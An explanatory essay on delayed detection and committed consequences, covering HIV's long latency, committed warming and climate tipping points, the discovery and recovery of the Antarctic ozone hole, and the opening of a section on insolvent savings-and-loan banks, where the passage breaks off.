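HIV went undetected for so long mainly because it takes years to cause AIDS. Rutherford, Lifson and colleagues followed 489 men from the City Clinic cohort and estimated that 13% would develop AIDS within five years of infection and 51% within ten (*Course of HIV-I infection in a cohort of homosexual and bisexual men*, 1990). In the meantime, most felt well and could pass the virus on.

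The early illnesses were easy to mistake for something else. In Haiti the most common first sign of HIV disease was tuberculosis, which was already present there. Doctors who later searched Haitian autopsy records for early AIDS looked only for rarer conditions. Among the New York men, 37% of those with HIV reported symptoms such as fever, cough or weight loss, but so did 17% of those without it. From January 1975, one man in New York had Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that later became one of the best-known signs of AIDS. A single case like his was an oddity, and doctors could not test for a virus that had not yet been discovered.

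Poor access to medical care also hid the disease. HIV had been in central Africa for decades longer than in the United States, yet American doctors identified AIDS first. Researchers then quickly found it established in central and east Africa. Medical records from Kinshasa after independence are scarce or missing. In Miami, 20 of the first 23 AIDS patients at Jackson Memorial Hospital were Haitian Americans, and nine of those had entered the country less than a year before their diagnosis. Those nine had almost certainly caught HIV in Haiti but were diagnosed only in the United States. The faster growth of the American epidemic probably also helped doctors identify AIDS, since it produced more cases close together.

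### Slow growth with a long lag

A ten-month doubling time for HIV is about 100 times as long as the three-day doubling time of Europe's first COVID-19 wave, but HIV was no easier to keep up with because its detection lag was also much longer. In Kinshasa after 1960, HIV infections doubled every two and a half years, so they could double almost four times, a 15-fold rise, during a ten-year lag. COVID-19 infections could rise only eightfold during a nine-day lag.

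The same arithmetic for the United States gives more than 11 doublings, or a factor of about 3,000. This is far too high because some people develop AIDS in much less than ten years, and because growth slowed as fewer uninfected people remained in the groups where the virus spread fastest. The 28 infections per AIDS case in San Francisco show how much these corrections matter. Epidemiologists can estimate infections by working backwards from AIDS cases, but only if they know roughly how long AIDS takes to develop.

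CDC investigators at first badly underestimated the time between HIV infection and symptoms. They linked 40 early patients through their sexual contacts and calculated an average of 10.5 months from contact to symptoms. If that had been right, infections would only have doubled in the time it took an infected person to develop symptoms. Worobey and colleagues explain that the men had almost certainly caught HIV years before the contacts in the study.

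The study also made a French-Canadian flight attendant famous as "Patient Zero". Investigators had labelled him with the letter O, for "outside California", which others misread as a zero. Many people came to believe he had brought AIDS to the United States. Worobey's team sequenced his virus and found that it was typical of American strains of the time, with no evidence that he was the source.

### The encouraging news of 1985

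In 1985 CDC reported on 31 City Clinic men who already had antibodies when they enrolled between 1978 and 1980. After an average of about five years, two had AIDS and eight had related conditions. Two-thirds of the men were still well, which CDC called "an encouraging indication" because it meant infection did not necessarily lead to rapid illness and death.

That was true, and CDC also said that nobody knew the long-term outlook. Of the 341 men in the Rutherford study who had caught HIV between 1977 and 1980, 49% had died of AIDS by the end of the 1980s, another 10% were living with AIDS, and only 19% had no signs of disease.

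The figures from 1985 were compatible with this outcome. Two AIDS cases among 31 men gave a 95% range of 0.8% to 21.4%, which includes the 13% that Rutherford and colleagues later estimated for the first five years. Assuming a constant yearly risk would have been a mistake, because 13% after five years would then imply only about 24% after ten. The real figure was 51%. The risk rose the longer a person had the virus, so five years of good health was little evidence that a person would stay well.

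A year later, Stevens and colleagues similarly found it "reassuring" that some men who had caught HIV at least five years earlier still had normal immune function, and suggested that AIDS might not be inevitable. But 71% of the men who had antibodies by 1981 had an abnormally low ratio of two kinds of immune cell, compared with 36% of those who developed antibodies later. The researchers recognised that this could mean the virus was steadily wearing down the immune system.

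### What an earlier warning could have changed

There was no effective treatment in the early 1980s, but people who knew about AIDS could avoid catching HIV. In the New York study, 64% of men had at least 20 casual partners in six months during their most sexually active period, compared with 18% in 1984. Most of the decline came after they heard about AIDS. Hepatitis A infections dropped sharply at the same time, which supports the men's reports.

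New HIV infections in the New York group nevertheless stayed high, probably because so many potential partners now had the virus that each encounter was riskier. In San Francisco, Hessol and colleagues found that new infections fell significantly in 1983, but by then far more men had HIV than in 1978. More than nine-tenths of the infections present in the City Clinic sample in 1984 had occurred since 1978, so a warning in 1978 would have reached most of these men before they were infected.

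## Committed warming and climate tipping points

Instruments have recorded the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air continuously since 1958, so the main cause of global warming has been visible in a way that the spread of COVID-19 or HIV was not. The delay is between the rise in CO2 and its effects, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and ice sheets can take even longer to melt. Climate scientists' estimates of the warming still "in the pipeline" range from roughly zero to 10°C. The scientists disagree less than this range suggests, because some estimates assume that greenhouse gas concentrations stay at today's level and others assume that emissions stop.

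People often confuse these two very different assumptions. Oceans and plants constantly absorb CO2, so its concentration can stay level only if people keep emitting enough to offset the absorption.

### If concentrations stay constant

The Earth warms when it absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends back to space. The difference is the energy imbalance, N, in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and other influences change the energy balance by an amount F, the forcing. A warmer planet also sends more energy to space, and the climate feedback parameter, λ, is the extra amount for each degree of warming. After T degrees of warming, the imbalance is:

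**N = F − λT**

If the forcing stays constant, the planet keeps warming until N reaches zero. Each further degree removes λ from the imbalance, so:

**remaining warming = N ÷ λ**

*How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average imbalance of 1.12 watts per square metre over 2013–2025. λ is the forcing from doubling CO2, about 3.7 watts per square metre, divided by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from that doubling. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C, so λ is about 1.24. Dividing 1.12 by 1.24 gives 0.9°C of warming still to come. Human activity had already caused 1.37°C by 2025, so the total would be about 2.3°C. The IPCC's likely range for sensitivity, 2.5 to 4°C, gives between 0.75 and 1.2°C still to come.

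Committed warming has grown even as the planet has warmed. Over 2006–2018 the imbalance averaged 0.79 W/m², which by the same method implies only 0.6°C of remaining warming. In *Earth's energy imbalance more than doubled in recent decades*, Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the size of the increase surprised researchers, and warn that scientists could lose the ability to measure the imbalance as satellites go out of service.

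The formula assumes that λ stays the same as the planet warms, which is probably wrong. In recent decades some parts of the ocean have warmed much less than others, in a pattern that has helped the planet shed heat. If the slower regions catch up, λ will fall and more warming will follow. *Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* estimates the total warming at present-day forcing as over 2°C with this effect included, compared with 1.31°C without it.

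### If emissions stop

The same equation shows why stopping emissions gives a different answer. Rearranged, it reads:

**T = (F − N) ÷ λ**

If concentrations stay constant, F stays fixed while N falls to zero, so the temperature rises. If people stop emitting CO2, oceans and plants keep absorbing it, so F falls too. When F and N fall by the same amount, the temperature does not change.

*Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 18 climate models. In each, CO2 rose by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level until total emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, somewhat more than people have emitted so far. Emissions then dropped to zero, and the model calculated how much CO2 the oceans and land absorbed. Methane, aerosols and land use stayed at pre-industrial levels throughout.

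The zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) here is the average temperature 40 to 59 years after emissions stop, minus the temperature when they stop. The mean across models was −0.07°C, with a range from −0.36 to 0.29°C. ZEC is therefore probably close to zero over 50 years, but the models disagree on whether the planet would warm or cool.

In the 50 years after emissions stopped, CO2 fell by an average of 76 parts per million. From a starting level of 550 parts per million, which is typical for this experiment, that drop would cut the forcing by about 0.8 watts per square metre. Meanwhile, the deep ocean warmed and drew less heat from the surface, so N fell too.

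No law of physics requires the two effects to match. Both depend partly on how quickly surface water mixes into the deep ocean, which may explain some of the agreement. But in every model MacDougall and colleagues analysed, the ocean absorbed too little CO2 to cancel the warming by itself. Carbon uptake by forests and soils had to make up the difference, and it varies widely between models.

*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in ten models. Emissions ran at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century and then stopped. Fifty years later, the ocean effect had added an average of 0.22°C and the fall in CO2 had taken away 0.23°C. Eight models showed slight cooling and two showed warming.

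Other recent estimates are lower. Williams (2025) reports a mean of −0.11°C from nine models. Borowiak, King and colleagues filtered out natural variability in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions* and got a median of −0.19°C. Natural variability matters because ZEC is a small difference between two temperatures that both fluctuate.

| Study | Central estimate of ZEC after 50 years | Range across models |
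|---|---:|---:|
| MacDougall and colleagues | −0.07°C | −0.36 to 0.29°C |
| Williams | −0.11°C | −0.30 to 0.28°C |
| Borowiak and colleagues | −0.19°C | −0.44 to 0.04°C |
| Sanderson and colleagues | −0.01°C | −0.19 to 0.33°C |

These studies share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the differences between their central estimates are small. Human activity is now warming the planet by 0.27°C a decade, so even 0.19°C of cooling would undo only about seven years of warming.

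ZEC may depend on how much the planet has warmed by the time emissions stop. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results in which ZEC stays near zero up to about 2°C of warming. Above that, most models show warming continuing after emissions stop. If this holds up, delaying emissions cuts also reduces the assurance that warming will stop when emissions do.

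These experiments cover only CO2. Methane, unlike long-lived CFCs, breaks down within about a decade, so its warming effect fades once emissions fall. In *Cooling after net zero*, Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung (2025) estimated with more than 95% confidence that temperatures would decline after net zero, with a median decline over several centuries of 40% of the warming. A later study led by Tarshish projects cooling of at least 0.6°C over the centuries after net zero if the world meets the Paris Agreement's target of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions this century, according to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026). Both results assume that emissions stay at net zero throughout.

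### Hansen's pipeline

The 10°C figure comes from *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), by the climate scientist James Hansen, formerly of NASA, and colleagues. They estimate climate sensitivity at 4.8°C ± 1.2°C, well above the IPCC's best estimate. They based this mainly on how much the Earth warmed between ice ages and the warmer periods that followed, for which scientists can estimate both temperature and forcing.

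The paper's climate sensitivity is equivalent to 1.2°C of warming for each watt per square metre of forcing. A draft of the paper (Hansen, 2022) put the forcing from greenhouse gases at 4.1 watts per square metre, which implies about 5°C of warming. Slow changes, such as the loss of ice sheets that reflect sunlight, roughly double this to 10°C over a very long time. Aerosols, the fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, would reduce the warming to 8°C if they stayed at today's level.

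Aerosols cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds, which hides some of the warming from greenhouse gases. They wash out of the air within weeks, while much of the CO2 stays for centuries. Armour and Roe point out that suddenly losing aerosols would cause rapid warming, so they distinguish a "transient commitment", the peak temperature after emissions stop, from an "ultimate commitment", the temperature once the climate has settled.

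Nobody knows exactly how much cooling aerosols cause, and a modest error in the estimate can greatly change the climate sensitivity inferred from recent warming. If aerosols offset 1.0 of the 4.1 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases, the net forcing is 3.1, and the observed warming and energy imbalance imply a sensitivity of about 2.6°C. If aerosols offset 1.7 instead, the same observations imply about 4.0°C. Removing the aerosols would eventually cause about 0.7°C of warming in the first case and 1.8°C in the second. This simple calculation leaves out smaller influences and the uneven warming of the oceans.

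*Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen et al., 2025) estimates climate sensitivity at 4.5°C. It argues that a 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel removed enough aerosol to add about 0.5 watts per square metre of forcing, and that this explains much of the exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024. Most other estimates of the shipping effect are 0.2 watts per square metre or lower. If those are right, the effect of the fuel limit is much weaker evidence for strong aerosol cooling, and so for high sensitivity.

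Faster warming does not settle the argument either. Hansen's 2023 paper predicted that the planet would warm by at least 0.27°C a decade after 2010, and the current rate matches that. But RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, showed that his projected trend is in the middle of the range from standard climate models for 2011 to 2050. Models with lower climate sensitivity predict similar warming over these decades, so the match is weak evidence for his estimate of sensitivity.

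Better measurements could resolve the physical disagreement about sensitivity and aerosols. The 10°C in the pipeline and a ZEC near zero seem to conflict mostly because they are defined differently. Hansen's figure assumes that greenhouse gases stay at today's level for as long as the ice sheets take to respond. According to the paper's abstract, "equilibrium warming is not 'committed' warming", and a rapid phase-out of emissions would prevent most of the equilibrium warming.

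MacDougall and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the IPCC's 2007 report, which emphasized the constant composition commitment. Many readers thought past emissions had made this warming unavoidable, but it came mainly from the future emissions needed to keep concentrations constant.

The physical disagreement affects ZEC much less than it affects warming at constant concentrations. Sanderson and colleagues measure the share of eventual warming that has already happened when emissions stop. If that share is 10% lower, the warming still due at constant concentrations rises by about 0.5°C, but ZEC after 50 years rises by only about 0.05°C. The deep ocean responds over centuries, so only about a tenth of the extra warming arrives in that time. However, the two models that kept warming had an average sensitivity of 4.4°C, against 2.8°C for the other eight. If Hansen is right, warming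 could well continue after emissions stop, but probably by only tenths of a degree over the first 50 years.

### Sea level and ice

Sea level would keep rising even if surface temperature stopped rising. The ocean would still be absorbing heat, because N can stay above zero while surface temperature is steady, and water expands as it warms. Land ice could also keep melting without further warming, since a glacier in a climate too warm for it shrinks until it reaches a new balance or disappears.

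The seas have risen by 23 cm since 1901, according to Forster and colleagues. They rose by an average of 3.67 mm a year over 2006–2025, more than double the rate in 1976–1995. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projects, with low confidence, a rise of about 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2°C.

Mountain glaciers respond faster than the ice sheets but are still far out of balance with the current climate. Zekollari, Schuster and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Glacier preservation doubled by limiting global warming to 1.5°C versus 2.7°C* that glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica would eventually lose 39% of their 2020 mass if the temperature stayed at its recent level of 1.2°C above pre-industrial. At 2.7°C they would lose about three-quarters.

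Some of this loss is very hard to avoid, because people would have to cool the planet to stop it, but much of the long-term rise in sea level still depends on future emissions. *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement and the legacy of delayed mitigation action* (Mengel, Nauels and colleagues, 2018) estimates that each five-year delay in the peak of CO2 emissions adds about 20 cm to sea level in 2300. The harm from waiting grows roughly in proportion to the delay, unlike in the first wave of COVID-19, when waiting twice as long did far more than twice the damage. But nobody alive today will see most of the harm from delayed emissions cuts.

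### Warning signals before a tipping point

The calculations so far assume that the climate responds smoothly. But past a tipping point, feedbacks within the system keep the change going. For example, as the surface of an ice sheet melts, it sinks to a lower altitude where the air is warmer, which melts it faster.

Some systems take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances before they tip, like a nudged ball rolling back to the middle of a bowl whose sides are gradually flattening. Scientists call this sign of instability critical slowing down, and they look for it in the small fluctuations that weather constantly causes.

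In a simple model, a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains a year later. A disturbance shrinks to under a tenth of its original size in four years if *a* is 0.5, but takes 22 years if *a* is 0.9. When disturbances last longer, new ones add to old ones and the system fluctuates more widely. The variance is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *a*²), so it is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. At the tipping point, *a* reaches 1 and the system no longer recovers.

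Researchers can estimate *a* from how closely each year's value resembles the previous year's. A rise in both this resemblance and the variance suggests that the system is losing stability. But researchers need decades of data to measure the trend, which is a detection lag of its own, and a system that changes quickly may tip before the signal is clear. The signal can also be false, because the statistics can change while the system stays equally stable if the weather becomes more persistent or instruments improve partway through the record.

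These problems are central to the dispute over the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. If it collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder and tropical rainfall would shift. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so for earlier years they infer its strength from sea surface temperatures.

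Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, found rising variance and slower recovery in North Atlantic temperatures since 1870. They assumed the circulation was moving steadily towards a threshold and extended the trend to the point where it would lose stability. They estimated a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

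Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They applied the method with different temperature datasets and different representations of the circulation, and got tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. The Ditlevsens' range does not account for the possibility that their model is wrong, or that the early temperature records, which come from a few ships, are misleading. Even if the warning signs are real, they do not provide a usable date for tipping.

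Results from climate models conflict too. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under extreme climate forcings* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that the circulation weakened but did not fully collapse in any of 34 models, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) examined simulations that run past 2100. In all nine with high emissions, the deep northern part of the circulation shut down, leaving a weak and shallow flow. Part of this conflict again comes from definitions, since a weak remaining flow can count as survival or as collapse.

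In the Drijfhout simulations, the decisive change comes when surface water in the far North Atlantic stops sinking in winter. The circulation then weakens over the next 50 to 100 years until it shuts down. Someone who monitored only the strength of the currents could therefore miss the decisive change.

### Crossing a threshold without tipping

A tray of ice cubes left on a kitchen table is immediately surrounded by air above the melting point, but most of the ice will survive if it goes back in the freezer within a few minutes. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, showed that parts of the climate can behave similarly. They used simple models of tipping systems and raised the temperature past each system's threshold before bringing it back to 1.5°C. A system did not tip if the overshoot was short compared with its response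 time.

For small overshoots, the largest safe overshoot is inversely proportional to the square of its duration. If a system can just survive 0.4°C above its threshold for 50 years, it can survive only 0.1°C for 100 years. Slow systems such as ice sheets and the AMOC allow more time than faster ones such as the Amazon rainforest, where a few dry decades could do lasting damage.

Hansen's 2008 paper had already distinguished crossing a threshold from becoming committed to the consequences. Ritchie and colleagues add a way to estimate the time between the two, which can be decades. But their method requires knowing the threshold and the response time, which are both very uncertain for most real systems. Even if an ice sheet avoids full collapse, it will have lost ice during the overshoot and may take thousands of years to regain it.

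For an overshoot to be brief, the temperature also has to come back down. A ZEC near zero means that the planet stays about as warm for at least several decades after CO2 emissions stop. Cutting methane would help, but a large reduction in temperature would probably require removing CO2 from the air. On the IPCC's central estimate, each 0.1°C of cooling would require removing about 220 billion tonnes, or roughly five years of emissions at the current rate. The length of an overshoot therefore depends on decisions and technology decades from now, and a government that counts on a brief one is relying on its successors to pay for the removal.

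Warm-water coral reefs may already be past their tipping point. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 scientists led by Tim Lenton at the University of Exeter, puts that point at about 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. Human-caused warming has reached 1.37°C, and the report concludes that reefs are crossing the threshold and that widespread dieback has begun. It also warns that below 2°C of warming, the AMOC could collapse and the Amazon could suffer widespread dieback.

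Peter Mumby, a coral scientist at the University of Queensland, agrees that reefs are declining but disputes the threshold, citing evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs could survive 2°C. Even the report says people could still keep reefs on a meaningful scale by returning warming to 1.2°C as fast as possible, and eventually to 1°C or less. Corals respond to heat within years, so there is much less time to reverse the warming for them than for an ice sheet.

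## The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 km up, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. By the early 1980s, about a third of the ozone over part of Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Chemists had warned since 1974 that industrial gases could destroy ozone, but they expected the loss to be slow and to start much higher up.

### The warning of 1974

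In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that released CFCs would last 40 to 150 years, until ultraviolet light in the stratosphere broke them apart and freed their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with ozone again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

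The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, but the danger did not look urgent. The reaction by which CFCs destroy ozone works best about 40 km up, where there is little ozone to lose. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that scientists expected the total amount of ozone overhead to fall by only about 1% a decade, and thought it would take at least ten years to distinguish that from natural variation.

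### The readings at Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s, using an instrument on the ground that records how much ultraviolet light gets through. The results are in Dobson units. A hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The October averages, in round numbers, were:

| Period | October ozone at Halley (Dobson units) |
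|---|---:|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | 310 |
| Early 1970s | 280 |
| 1980 to 1982 | 230 |
| 1984 | 200 |

Ozone over Halley fell by about 80 units in little more than a decade, whereas a fall of 1% a decade would have removed only about three. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985 and suggested that chlorine was responsible. In hindsight the fall was already large by 1980, but somebody had to check the readings by hand. That was one of Shanklin's first tasks after joining in 1977, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

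### What happened to the satellite data

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had measured ozone over the whole planet since 1978, yet the British published first. NASA's software flagged the low readings as suspect but did not delete them as errors, contrary to the usual explanation. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, explain that the software flagged these readings because it compared each measurement with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, covering 200 to 650 Dobson units, and could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The threshold for flagging low readings was 180 units, according to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017). Even Farman, who thought NASA had handled the data badly, agreed that it had not deleted the low readings.

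NASA processed the October 1983 data in June 1984 (Schmidt says August) and noticed the surge of flagged readings within hours. The satellite was well past its design life of one year, so the team first suspected a fault. It then checked the readings against those from the American station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. That was an ordinary value, roughly twice the satellite's. The South Pole figures were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. Halley's figures could have exposed the mistake, but they were not in the international archive that NASA used. Correct South Pole data arrived in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference in Prague, and it presented the first map of the hole there the following August.

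NASA therefore took 22 months to go from the measurement to a public presentation, and the flag itself caused very little of that delay. NASA spent eight months working through a processing backlog, four misled by the South Pole figures, two preparing the summary and eight waiting for the conference.

Farman remembered this differently, saying in an oral history that NASA's system had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. The summary is good evidence against his account, because NASA submitted it five months before the British paper appeared.

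Researchers missed other chances to compare their data. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units at Halley. The letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team, which had not yet processed the data anyway. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi described low ozone over Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups more than blind trust in an algorithm, and the timeline supports that.

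### Why the loss was abrupt

The models had left out polar clouds. In most of the stratosphere, nearly all the chlorine from CFCs ends up in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough (below about −78°C) for thin clouds to form. The two compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone between about 12 and 20 km up, where most of the ozone is.

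At that height there are few free oxygen atoms to keep the 1974 reaction going. But when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, it becomes chlorine monoxide, and two chlorine monoxide molecules can join together. Sunlight then splits the pair and frees both chlorine atoms. Because this takes two molecules, the rate depends on the square of the concentration, so twice as much chlorine monoxide destroys ozone four times as fast. A steady rise in chlorine could therefore cause a loss that was hard to see for years and then grew quickly.

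The ozone hole was not a tipping point in the sense used for ice sheets, because the loss is reversible. Ozone returns every summer when the polar vortex breaks up and fresh air flows in, and the spring losses shrink as chlorine declines.

### A treaty before the proof

In 1985 nobody had worked out the cloud chemistry, and there were two credible explanations for the ozone loss besides chlorine. Air with little ozone might have been rising from below, or the solar cycle might have been responsible. Farman rejected the rising-air explanation because winds and temperatures over Halley had not shifted in the five years when ozone fell most. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and an aircraft campaign in August and September 1987 provided the decisive evidence for chlorine.

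Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. They could act so soon because talks had begun long before anyone reported the hole. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) traces the talks from a United Nations action plan in 1977, through negotiations that started in 1981, to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which required cooperation on research but no cuts.

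Bhartia and McPeters suggest that the hole may not have directly influenced the signing of the Protocol, but they have no doubt that it helped the public and politicians accept the phase-out. Even without proof of the cause, an unexpected loss of that size must have made delay harder to defend. The original Protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After the aircraft results, governments tightened the limits in 1990 and again in 1992.

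### How the stock outlasts the emissions

Halving emissions would not have stopped CFCs from building up. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so roughly a hundredth of the stock breaks down each year. Suppose the air holds 100 units of CFC-12 and people emit six more a year while one breaks down, so the stock grows by five. If people halve emissions to three, it still grows by two. To keep the stock level, they have to cut emissions by five-sixths, to one unit a year.

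If emissions stop completely, the share left after *t* years is:

**share remaining = e^(−t ÷ lifetime)**

CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, has a lifetime of about 50 years. The formula gives:

| Years after emissions stop | CFC-11 remaining | CFC-12 remaining |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 37% | 61% |
| 100 | 14% | 37% |

This is committed depletion. It is easier to calculate than committed warming, which depends on the balance between large opposing effects.

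Emissions have not stopped completely. Old insulation and landfills still leak banned chemicals (Axios, *Ozone layer on track for full recovery*, 2025). The Montreal Protocol also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that its use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that its use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes.

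### Recovery so far

Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000, 13 years after the treaty. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

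Reimann and colleagues estimate that emissions from raw materials will delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years (range six to 11), to about 2073. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports this alongside the 2040 date, which makes the delay look like 33 years, but the two dates probably refer to different things. Subtracting seven years from 2073 gives 2066, which fits when chlorine and bromine would have returned to their 1980 level without the delay. Ozone itself can recover earlier, partly because rising CO2 cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone there.

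Weather changes the size of the ozone hole so much that a single year is weak evidence of the trend. Scientists define the hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. In 2025 it was among the five weakest since 1992, and at its worst 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million over 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and estimates that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

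Scientists needed decades of data to confirm that the Montreal Protocol was working. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared the observed pattern of recovery across heights and months with the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine. It attributed the recovery to the decline in ozone-depleting substances with 95% confidence, nearly four decades after governments signed the treaty.

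### The hidden CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. But in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that emissions had risen by about 25% after 2012, probably because someone was making it again.

Atmospheric CFC-11 was still declining, but only about half as fast as before. The additional emissions, about 13,000 tonnes a year, were roughly a quarter of 1% of the CFC-11 already in the air, so the change took years to stand out. The researchers also had to consider whether changes in winds or faster leaks from old foam could explain the slowdown. Emissions had been elevated for five or six years when they published.

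The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase. Because the illegal production stopped early, it probably delayed ozone recovery only slightly.

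This was adversarial delay, because the producers were hiding what they did. They could keep CFC-11 out of official statistics, but instruments could still detect it in the air. Such detection depends on having enough instruments in the right places. In November 2026, governments could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. They were also trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

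### A world without the Protocol

Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated what would have happened if production of ozone-depleting substances had kept growing by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until the early 2050s, then almost disappears within about five years because the air there has cooled enough for reactions like those that destroy ozone over Antarctica.

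The simulation probably overstates what the Protocol prevented, because it assumes that nobody would have cut production even as the damage became severe. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) studied a shorter period, for which that assumption matters less, and estimated that the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 without the Protocol.

### Why it ended well

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore restrict production without changing the habits of millions of people. Substitutes existed for some uses and companies could develop them for others, so nobody had to give up refrigeration. Scientists could measure CFCs directly in the air. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the damage reverses once chlorine levels fall.

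The 1974 theory didn't predict the hole, but it gave Farman's team a likely cause as soon as they saw the readings, and it meant that diplomats already had a draft framework for responding. Schmidt argues that if Farman had not found the hole, NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have done so, with much the same effect on the negotiations.

Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have chosen compounds based on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently and does not need polar clouds to do it. Crutzen thought bromine compounds would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

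## Insolvent banks kept open: US savings and loans and Japan

A lender can become insolvent even when all its borrowers pay on time. For example, a lender might hold $100 million of mortgages at a fixed 6%, with 12 equal yearly payments left, and owe its depositors $95 million. If market interest rates then rose to 12%, the mortgages would be worth less than the lender owes.

The borrowers go on paying $11.9 million a year between them. But an investor who could earn 12% elsewhere would pay much less than $100 million for those payments:

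**value of the mortgages = $11.9 million × (1 − 1.12⁻¹²) ÷ 0.12 ≈ $74 million**

| $ million | In the accounts | At market value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mortgages | 100 | 74 |
| Deposits | 95 | 95 |
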